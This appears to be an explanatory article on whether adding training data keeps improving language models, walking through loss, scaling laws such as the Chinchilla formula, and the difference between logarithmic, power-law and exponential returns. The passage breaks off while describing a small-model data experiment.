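# Does more training data alone keep improving generative AI? Benchmark gains and the difference between linear and exponential returns

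## The claim that more data makes models better, and the terms needed to judge it

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code after training on large collections of existing material. The best-known systems are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have trained successive generations of these models on more and more data, and the models have become far more capable. Many people have concluded that adding data makes a model better. Some investors go further and expect exponential gains in what the models can do or in what companies earn from them.

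The rule is a series of claims, and a person can accept the first and reject the last. To see where one claim could be true and the next false, readers need to know how developers make a model and what they measure along the way.

### From raw text to a finished model

Language models read and predict text in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list. Olmo 3, the example in Kasy's Oxford lecture slides, *Foundations of machine learning* (2027), has a list of about 100,000 tokens. The Allen Institute for AI published the model in 2025 with all its data and training code. A text usually has more tokens than words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

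Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. A model is essentially a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how pretraining sets them. The developers start with random parameters and feed in a passage from the training data. At each position, the model assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next. A program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, scores the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real passage more probable. It then repeats the process with the next passage. Olmo 3's developers trained it this way on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and papers, then on two much smaller sets with the same objective: 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and reasoning, and 50 billion tokens from long documents.

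The error score is the loss, and it is worth computing once by hand. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and do the same for the earlier words. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. With invented probabilities, and with each word counting as one token, the calculation looks like this:

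| Text so far | Actual next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The model's loss on this sentence is the average, 2.84, which excludes the opening "I" because no text comes before it. If further training doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, its entry falls to 3.22 and the average falls to 2.61. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' token list would have a loss of 10.8.

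Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same average. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 17, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely words at every step. Greene gives the loss in bits and treats it as a measure of compression. A word to which the model assigns probability 0.02 takes about 5.6 bits to store, and raising that probability to 0.04 saves one bit, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it more.

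No amount of training, data or model size can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "I really like", for example, a writer might continue with "coffee" or "her". If these were the only continuations and were equally common in real text, the best possible model would give each a probability of one half, and its loss at that point would still be 0.69. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss.

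The loss that matters is measured on held-out data, which is text that developers keep out of training and use only for measurement. A large model can memorise passages from its training data, so a low loss on those passages would reveal little about how well it predicts new text. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their tokens, about 3%, for this purpose. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, omits four Wikipedia-related tests of text prediction because the model's training data contained all of their text.

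Even on held-out data, loss has limits as a measure of model quality. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss measures only pretraining and that it varies with the dataset and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces shorter tokens makes each one easier to predict. If two companies use different datasets or tokenizers, the difference between a loss of 2.6 for one's model and 2.8 for the other's may be meaningless.

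Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training or running a model takes. Kaplan and colleagues put training at roughly six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. Doubling the data therefore doubles the compute unless the model is made half as large. "More data alone" can mean adding data while holding either the model size or the compute fixed, and the two experiments may well give different answers. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes a pretrained model as an approximation of its data whose detail also depends on numerical precision and on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

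A freshly pretrained model continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or a problem solver. Kasy describes three steps in the post-training of Olmo 3. The developers first train the model on demonstrations, which are prompts with good responses. They then use pairs of responses in which evaluators preferred one. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which makes responses more probable when they earn a reward, here on tasks with checkable results. In Raschka's rough division, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training makes that knowledge accessible, and the harness, the software around the model, puts it to use. A chatbot can therefore improve a great deal from one year to the next without any new pretraining data.

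Researchers usually measure a model's improvement with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. LAMBADA consists of passages with the last word missing, and the score is the percentage of words that the model fills in correctly. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 76.2% when the prompt contained only the passage, and 86.4% when it also contained several solved examples. Only the prompt differed, so the model's parameters and its loss on held-out text were the same in both cases. Loss and benchmark scores are different measurements, and a claim that they are linked needs a separate argument.

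### Where the belief in scale came from

The belief that more data improves models predates the chatbots. In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu already called it "widely believed" that more data and larger models should improve accuracy. To measure the effect, their paper *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided large training sets into portions, starting at a tenth of a percent or less and roughly doubling each time. They then searched for the best-fitting model for each portion and scored every model on the same validation set, which had no overlap with the training data. The experiments took about 50 years of processing time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. In all four fields, they found a range of data sizes over which the error followed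 a power law, meaning that multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplies the error by a fixed factor. They expected the error to stop falling eventually, at a level called the irreducible error, but reached that level only on toy problems.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did something similar in January 2020 for the Transformer, the network design that most language models now use. Their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and their models up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found smooth power laws for data, model size and compute, but each law holds only while the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. If the data grow and the model does not, returns diminish. They advised putting most of a larger compute budget into model size. They estimated that ten times the compute calls for a model about five times larger and not quite twice the data.

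GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and tested the prediction at a larger scale. It had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind, and its loss stayed close to the predicted curve over a further hundredfold increase in compute. An earlier paper had looked at a 1.5% gain on the LAMBADA benchmark from doubling model size and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted that paper and replied that the path still looked promising, and many researchers agreed with them. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion about GPT-3 in which participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale. Several of them expected much larger models to continue the trend.

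GPT-3, though, was a poor test of the effect of more data. The training text grew 14-fold from its predecessor GPT-2, from 40 to 570 gigabytes, while the parameters grew more than 100-fold, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. Brown and colleagues also trained all eight models they compared on benchmarks, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smooth benchmark curves that impressed people in 2020 showed how performance changed with model size.

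### The argument in five premises

To get from "more data" to the growth that investors hope for, one needs all of the following:

1. More data lowers loss in a regular way.
2. Lower loss raises benchmark scores in a regular way.
3. Developers can get enough useful data.
4. Outsiders can trust the published evidence.
5. Steady gains amount to exponential growth in capability or revenue, or produce it.

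A gain is "regular" if a formula fitted to small training runs predicts the result of larger ones. A regular gain can still be so small that it is barely worth the money.

Premise 3 depends on the word "useful". Developers can always get more tokens by repeating old text or having a model write new text, but those tokens may not be as useful as fresh human writing.

Premise 4 belongs on the list because much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. For example, the loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 cover 13 of its own models on held-out code from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

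Premise 5 contains two claims. "Amount to" is a claim about the shape of a curve, which anyone with the numbers can check. "Produce" is a claim about causes. Better models might speed up the research that leads to still better ones, or each small improvement might open a much larger market. The causal claim could be true even if the curve is nothing like an exponential.

Hardly anyone defends all five premises together. People who invest money on the assumption that they are true come closest. The blog post *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question* describes everyone who builds or invests in AI as betting that models will keep getting better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, firmly supports the first premises in the chain. He argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large body of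 data, and that progress on such predictors is the key to understanding advances in AI. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) grants that returns diminish but holds that progress remains economically meaningful, a much weaker claim than premise 5.

A larger group accepts the first premise but questions a later one. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call scaling laws "a remarkably consistent empirical finding", and Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review* reaches a similar conclusion about loss across many architectures and tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reject premise 2 in the title of their paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Downstream tasks are the kind that benchmarks test. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* regards the easiest gains, from larger models on web data, as exhausted,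 and looks to data quality and better algorithms for the next ones. On premise 4, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, warn that the choice of equation, training setup or optimization method can change a study's conclusions. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, challenges premise 5 by retelling a parable about the years before the Boeing 747, when aircraft had become steadily faster for so long that some people expected commercial space travel soon.

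Some people doubt that this kind of training leads where its supporters think, or that it still works. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed want agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and they call synthetic data, meaning artificially generated training data, "a big mistake". At the end of 2024, it was common to doubt that model scaling still worked at all. Two years had passed since GPT-4 without a convincing leap from any large laboratory, and Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl (2024) discussed the question in *Is AI progress slowing down?*. Anyone who thinks scaling has stopped working has given up premise 2, and perhaps premise 1 as well. Raschka disagrees, saying that pretraining never reached a plateau and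 only became boring.

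## Linear, logarithmic, power-law and exponential returns

Whether a curve seems to have plateaued depends partly on how it is plotted, and people use "exponential" to describe very different curves. Four shapes cover most of the discussion. In each, x is the input, such as billions of training tokens, and y is the output, such as a benchmark score.

With a linear return, y = a + bx, and each extra unit of input adds the same amount. With a logarithmic (or log-linear) return, y = a + b log₁₀ x, and each tenfold increase in input adds the same b points. With a power law, the shape that Hestness and colleagues found for error, y = axᵏ, and doubling the input always multiplies the output by 2ᵏ. With an exponential return, y = agˣ, and each extra unit of input multiplies the output by g. Here is one example of each:

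| Return | Formula | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = 10x | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Logarithmic | y = 10 + 10 log₁₀ x | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Power law | y = 10√x | 10 | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| Exponential | y = 10 × 1.1ˣ⁻¹ | 10 | 24 | about 125,000 | about 2 × 10⁴² |

At x = 10 the exponential curve is still well below both the linear and power-law curves, so a short run of results may not be enough to tell which shape the returns follow. The power law in the table has an exponent k of one half. Any k between 0 and 1 gives diminishing returns, and any k above 1 gives increasing returns. The power laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to loss have negative exponents because loss falls as the input grows.

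### The same curve on different axes

A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The power law from the table therefore looks different depending on the axes. On ordinary axes it flattens, because each unit of input adds 2.4 points on average between x = 1 and x = 10 but only 0.24 between 100 and 1,000. With a logarithmic horizontal axis it gets steeper, because the values 10, 32, 100 and 316 are plotted at equal horizontal intervals. With both axes logarithmic it is a straight line.

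Logarithmic returns appear as a straight line when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a "log-x chart" in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) and warns that it makes progress look better than it is. People are used to charts where the vertical axis is logarithmic, such as the chart of Moore's law, on which a straight line means that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. On a log-x chart, a straight line means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the input by the same factor again.

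The phrase "exponential data for linear gains" means the same thing. Solving the logarithmic formula for the input gives x = 10^((y − a)/b). In the table's example, going from 10 points to 20 takes 9 more units of data, from 20 to 30 takes 90, and from 30 to 40 takes 900. The data required grow exponentially, so the return on them is logarithmic. With an exponential return, each small addition of data would multiply the result.

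The term "orders of magnitude" (OOMs) makes differences sound smaller than they are. The essay *Will scaling work* estimates that developers may be five orders of magnitude short of the data they need. Its author worries that people hear this as five times too little, when it means 100,000 times too little. On the table's logarithmic curve, five times the data adds 7 points and 100,000 times the data adds 50.

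### Inputs that grow exponentially in time

Most charts of AI progress have years on the horizontal axis, and that changes the picture again. Suppose the input multiplies by g every year, so that x = x₀gᵗ after t years. Put this into the logarithmic formula:

y = (a + b log₁₀ x₀) + (b log₁₀ g) × t

Both brackets are constants, so y is linear in t. Exponential growth in the input exactly offsets the logarithmic return.

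Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On a benchmark that gained 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, growth at that pace would add about 7 points a year. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would be about 3 points. If developers added the same absolute amount of compute each year, the annual gain would keep shrinking. Scores can therefore rise steadily for several years despite steeply diminishing returns, as long as developers keep multiplying the compute they use.

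Under a power law with exponent k, if the input grows by a factor g each year, the output grows by a factor gᵏ each year, which is exponential growth over time. With k = 0.5 and compute growing fivefold a year, the output would grow about 2.2-fold a year, even though each extra unit of compute would add less than the one before. An exponential trend over time therefore doesn't prove that returns are exponential.

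### An illustration: one learner, two tests

The choice of test can also change the shape of the curve. In an example with invented numbers, a language has a million words, and the r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/r. Word frequencies in real text roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. A learner reads running text and knows a word after seeing it ten times.

The sum of 1/r over all million ranks is about 14.4, so the word of rank r makes up 1/(14.4r) of the text. After reading N words, the learner has seen that word N/(14.4r) times on average. The count is at least ten for every word up to rank N/144, so a learner who has read a million words knows roughly the 6,900 most common words.

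The learner now takes two vocabulary tests. The first draws words by frequency, as if from a page of ordinary text. The score is the share of running text that the known words cover, which is the sum of 1/r over the known ranks, divided by 14.4. The sum grows with the natural logarithm of the number of known words, so each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 to the sum, or 16 points to the score. The second test draws words uniformly from the dictionary, so the score is the share of the million words that the learner knows.

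| Words read | Score, words drawn by frequency | Score, words drawn uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.5% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 49.5% | 0.07% |
| 1 million | 65.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 million | 81.5% | 6.9% |
| 100 million | 97.5% | 69.5% |

The learner picks up one new word for every 144 words of text from start to finish, and its score on the uniform test is a straight line on linear axes. On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, the frequency test gives a straight line, while the uniform score stays near zero and then rises steeply. Someone who saw only the uniform scores on that chart might mistake this rise for a sudden new ability.

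Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that memorises an item after seeing it once and errs only on items it has never seen. If item i has frequency θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ summed over all items. Each term is the chance that the item comes up next multiplied by the chance that it was missing from the training data. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. With infinitely many items whose frequency falls with rank r as 1/r^(1+α), the error follows a power law, n^(−β), where β = α/(1 + α). For α = 1, a hundred times the data cuts the error to a tenth. For α = 0.1, ten times the data cuts the error by only about a fifth.

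In this model, the distribution of the data determines the shape of the curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) reports that several later theories of scaling laws build on this result. Hutter's learner cannot generalise, whereas a real model can often guess a rare word from its parts or context. The toy model explains how slow power laws can arise, but it does not show which curve a given language model will follow.

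### Ord's argument from diminishing returns

Ord thinks that people have been too impressed by scaling laws. His argument in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. Steady gains in AI performance take exponentially growing amounts of compute.
2. In computer science, exponential cost for linear gains is normally a sign that a problem is intractable, at least for the method in use.
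3. Better algorithms lower the cost by a constant factor and leave its exponential growth in place.
4. So scaling, judged by what it returns on resources, is going badly.

For the first premise, Ord points to a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1 in 2024. It shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale. Loss follows a power law, which is in principle better than a logarithmic return, but Ord finds this little reassurance because the exponents are so small. He takes Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, defines accuracy as one divided by loss, and finds that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy and the data required as the 11th. Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute, or 2¹¹ (about 2,000) times the data if data were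 the only bottleneck. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that one more halving would need another million-fold increase and that the halving after that would probably be "game over".

The second premise comes from the theory of algorithms. Each extra digit on a combination lock multiplies the time needed to try every setting by ten, and trying them faster barely helps. Ord does not call o1 a brute-force method, but he notes that other researchers got nearly straight lines on log-x charts, for scores between about 20% and 80%, simply by running models up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its compute axis, so outsiders cannot tell how much better than brute force o1 is.

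On the third premise, Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. If gaining ten more points took ten times as much compute before such a cut, it still does afterwards, though the starting amount is smaller.

Ord reads the smooth curves as evidence of poor but predictable scaling, rather than of efficiency. He does not conclude that the companies were foolish. When researchers found the scaling laws, there was room to spend thousands of times more than anyone had spent on a training run, and the possible reward, software that replaces much of human labour, could justify the expense. He also allows that financial returns may grow much faster than technical scores.

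### Arbitrary units, falling costs and new methods

A benchmark score depends on which tasks the designer chose, whereas the number of digits on a lock is a fixed property of the lock. Needing exponentially more resources to raise a score is therefore weaker evidence that a problem is intractable. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the typical benchmark as a "grab-bag" of tasks, many of which may cluster around one level of difficulty. FrontierMath, for example, consists of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point jump means 60 more solved problems, which could reflect a broad advance or one new skill that many similar problems required. Such scores can rank models roughly, but the bends in a curve of them mean little.

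Loss has a more definite unit, but the choice of zero still matters. Ord's figure of a million times more compute to halve the loss treats zero loss as the target, even though part of the loss is irreducible. If that part were 1.9, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 would reduce the avoidable error from 4.1 to 1.1, or to roughly a quarter. That is a better return than a halving, though it still takes a million times more compute.

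Shrinking gains in accuracy can produce growing gains in the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a task with many steps, where a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The task length that the model completes half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The gains in accuracy shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but each multiplies the task length by about ten.

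The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words with number values and asking them to keep a running total. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Larger models kept an accurate total for more steps even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first step, so a single-step test would have missed most of the benefit of size.

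*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures the performance of real systems by task length. It uses the time horizon defined by METR, an evaluation organisation, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, then the horizon must be a power law of training compute. They checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share training methods. After allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope on log-log axes explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points covering about four orders of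 magnitude. The points levelled off somewhat at the top, and the team does not consider two families decisive.

The same growth in compute can produce a logarithmic gain on one scale and a power-law gain on another, so the need for exponentially more compute is not inherent in the problem. Progress still takes a lot of compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A task that is twice as long also need not bring in twice as much revenue, whichever scale is used.

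One counterargument is that returns may be logarithmic, but falling costs make this matter less. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. On a benchmark that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer with a flat budget would gain 1.7 points a year from better chips alone. Ord himself estimated that cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut costs about fourfold each year, which would add 6 points. Logarithmic returns can thus give steady progress on a flat budget, though more slowly than if spending also multiplied. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he expected only a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027 on.

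Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how changes of method affect scaling, which bears directly on Ord's third premise. They trained a modern Transformer and an older version without four refinements introduced after 2017, both at a range of sizes. The two scaling curves had almost the same slope, so the refinements had only lowered the constant, as the premise requires. But the exponent did change between the LSTM and the Transformer, the network design that displaced it, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

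Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move to Transformers, and a later correction in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the exact share depends on a very long extrapolation. Even so, the premise seems to hold for most improvements but fail for the most important one. Ord allows for this, since he counts a steeper slope as real progress and takes the human mind, which learns without an internet's worth of text, as proof that much more efficient methods exist. But a steeper power law can still have diminishing returns, and the experiments don't show when the next change of that kind will come.

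### A projection that better use of models overtook

The forecast in *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is a good test of the argument. It starts from a chart in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI had models of different sizes attempt each of 23 programming problems many times. It took the logarithm of the success rate on each problem, averaged the results, and obtained a smooth power law in compute.

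Lohn redrew the curve on axes that a budget office would recognise. He converted compute into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and converted the averaged logarithm into the probability that a program works. On the new axes the curve flattened sharply. CSET's summary gives these rounded figures, to which the last column adds the average gain per tenfold increase:

| Training budget | Projected pass rate | Points gained per tenfold increase |
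|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% | – |
| $100 million | about 75% | 10 |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 5 |
| $1 trillion | about 90% | 3.3 |

The return in pass rate is worse than logarithmic, since each time spending is multiplied by the same factor, the pass rate rises by fewer points. Part of the reason is that a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink near the top for any model. The projection still supports Ord's first premise, because reaching 90% by enlarging GPT-4 alone would have been absurdly expensive.

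When Lohn checked in November 2023, a system that used GPT-4 itself, adapted for programming, already held the record of 94.4% on the same set of programming problems. By his estimate, reaching that score through scale alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The two numbers are not perfectly comparable, because the projection covered 23 problems of one difficulty level and the record covered the full set. But GPT-4's listed score on the full set was 67%, below the 74% on Lohn's curve, which suggests that the record-holder faced the harder test. The curve may well have correctly described how much a larger training budget would raise scores with everything else unchanged, but it was out of date as a forecast of the best achievable score before the report appeared.

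## Adding data to an otherwise unchanged model

Lohn's projection enlarged the whole training budget. Premise 1 concerns a narrower change, the same model trained on more text, and most estimates of its effect rest on one formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and read 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team approximated the final loss as

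L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants fitted to the runs. It is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the team built to test its conclusions.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor of the text. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for a finite model, because a Transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. B/Dᵇ is the penalty for finite training, which uses only a sample of text and adjusts the parameters a limited number of times. Adding data without changing anything else shrinks only B/Dᵇ, so the loss cannot fall below E + A/Nᵃ.

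### The example of a 70-billion-parameter model

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again for Epoch AI:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With that many parameters, the second term is 0.0815, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.899, no matter how much text the model trains on.

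| Training tokens | Penalty for finite model | Penalty for finite training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 14 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.931 |
| 140 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0139 | 1.913 |
| Unlimited | 0.0815 | 0 | 1.899 |

The first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.043. The second lowers it by 0.018 and takes ten times as many extra tokens. Each tenfold increase shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor to 43% of its previous size, so the gains are small but regular in the sense of premise 1. Perplexity falls from 7.2 to 6.9 and then to 6.8, with a floor of 6.7.

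The irreducible loss makes up 92% of the loss in the first row. Halving the part that data can remove takes about 6.7 times as much data, since 2^(1/0.3658) ≈ 6.7. Ord estimated that halving the whole loss would take 2,000 times as much. More data therefore reduces the removable loss faster than his number suggests, but there is much less of it to remove. Ord used Kaplan and colleagues' laws, which have no irreducible term. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving this term out can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

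The third decimal in the table is not very reliable. Epoch AI's standard error on E is 0.03, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the loss values themselves. 140 trillion tokens is also 280 times the 500 billion used in the longest original runs. The first paper's constants came from a fitting procedure that stopped too early. With those constants, the first tenfold increase in data would lower the loss by 0.068 instead of 0.043, but the gains would still shrink as the loss approached a floor.

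Because the formula adds its two penalties, it also implies that ten times the data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. This is probably too simple. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the recovered data and got nearly the same constants as Epoch AI. When they then fitted a separate curve for each model size, with its own floor and exponent, the average squared error fell to about a sixth of its previous value. The data exponents were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

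Even E depends on the setup. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the formula to small two-layer Transformers with a context of at most 100 tokens and got an E of 2.80. Some of the difference from 1.82 may come from the dataset and tokenizer, but a model that sees less of the preceding text also has less information for predicting the next token. E is safest read as the loss that more data and more parameters of the same kind would not remove, and a different design might have a lower E.

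In a more recent experiment, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept a model fixed at 290 million parameters and did 50 training runs on between 1 and 35 billion tokens. They tuned the training settings at each data size so that poor settings would not distort the curve. The best validation losses followed a power law.

### More tokens, bigger models or more passes

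People also say "scaling data" when they mean increasing tokens and parameters together. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares a model to a telescope, with model size as the aperture and the amount of data as the exposure time. More data partly makes up for a smaller model, as a long exposure does for a small aperture, but model size and data share the same compute budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. In one of their three methods, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, with larger models getting fewer tokens. At every budget, the loss was lowest at some middle size. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly with the square root of compute, so if the model doubles in size, the training data should double too.

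The formula explains why. Training takes about 6ND operations, so at a fixed budget 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters cut the penalty for a finite model by about 0.35% of itself, and the missing tokens raise the penalty for finite training by about 0.37% of itself. The split is best when the two effects cancel, which happens when

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

For Chinchilla the two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275, almost equal. Because the exponents a and b are also nearly equal, N and D have to grow at nearly the same rate to keep the two sides balanced.

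Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, was far from balanced. It had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes the parameter side 0.0175 and the data side 0.0483. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the data. The formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the gains in efficiency to correcting this imbalance.

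Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most new compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues trace their disagreement with this partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers usually lower over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, so their measurements at smaller amounts of data came from models whose learning rate was still high, which made training on less data look worse than it is. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of the disagreement in two-layer models by changing only whether they counted the parameters that represent individual tokens.

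The next table compares the two uses of a larger budget, starting from Chinchilla. In the middle column, the model stays at 70 billion parameters and the whole increase goes to tokens. In the right-hand column, parameters and tokens increase by the same factor.

| Training compute | Loss, more tokens only | Loss, balanced growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 1.931 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 1.913 | 1.886 |
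| 10,000× | 1.901 | 1.848 |

At ten times the compute, it hardly matters whether the model grows along with the data. At a hundred times, the balanced model has 700 billion parameters, and its loss is already lower than the smaller model could reach with any amount of text. Loss can keep falling towards 1.817 if model and data continue to grow together, though each equal reduction takes more compute than the last.

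The balanced ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by up to 15% and repeated the fit with three versions of them. The constants barely changed, and the ratio stayed near 20. But the ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company that expects heavy use may have good reason to train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter and accept the diminishing returns.

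A third meaning of data scaling is spending more compute on the same tokens. The Chinchilla formula does not cover this case because it assumes that the model sees each piece of text only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues held the data fixed and found that the usual methods, making more passes over the data and adding parameters, eventually led to overfitting, in which the model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Larger models gave steady gains again only after the researchers raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to 30 times its usual level. Premise 3 covers how much repeated text is worth.

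### An experiment with 128 to 131,072 passages

In ordinary pretraining, each extra token adds both new text and a little more training, and B/Dᵇ combines the two effects. Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, tried to separate them in a very small model. They froze GPT-2's token representations and trained a single layer with 2.4 million parameters on top. The training text was news articles cut into passages of 1,024 tokens. The training sets ranged from 128 passages to 131,072 (134 million tokens), and each was twice the size of the previous one and contained all of it.

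In the first version, the model went through each set 150 times. Accuracy was how often its top guess for the next token was right on 20,000 held-out passages.

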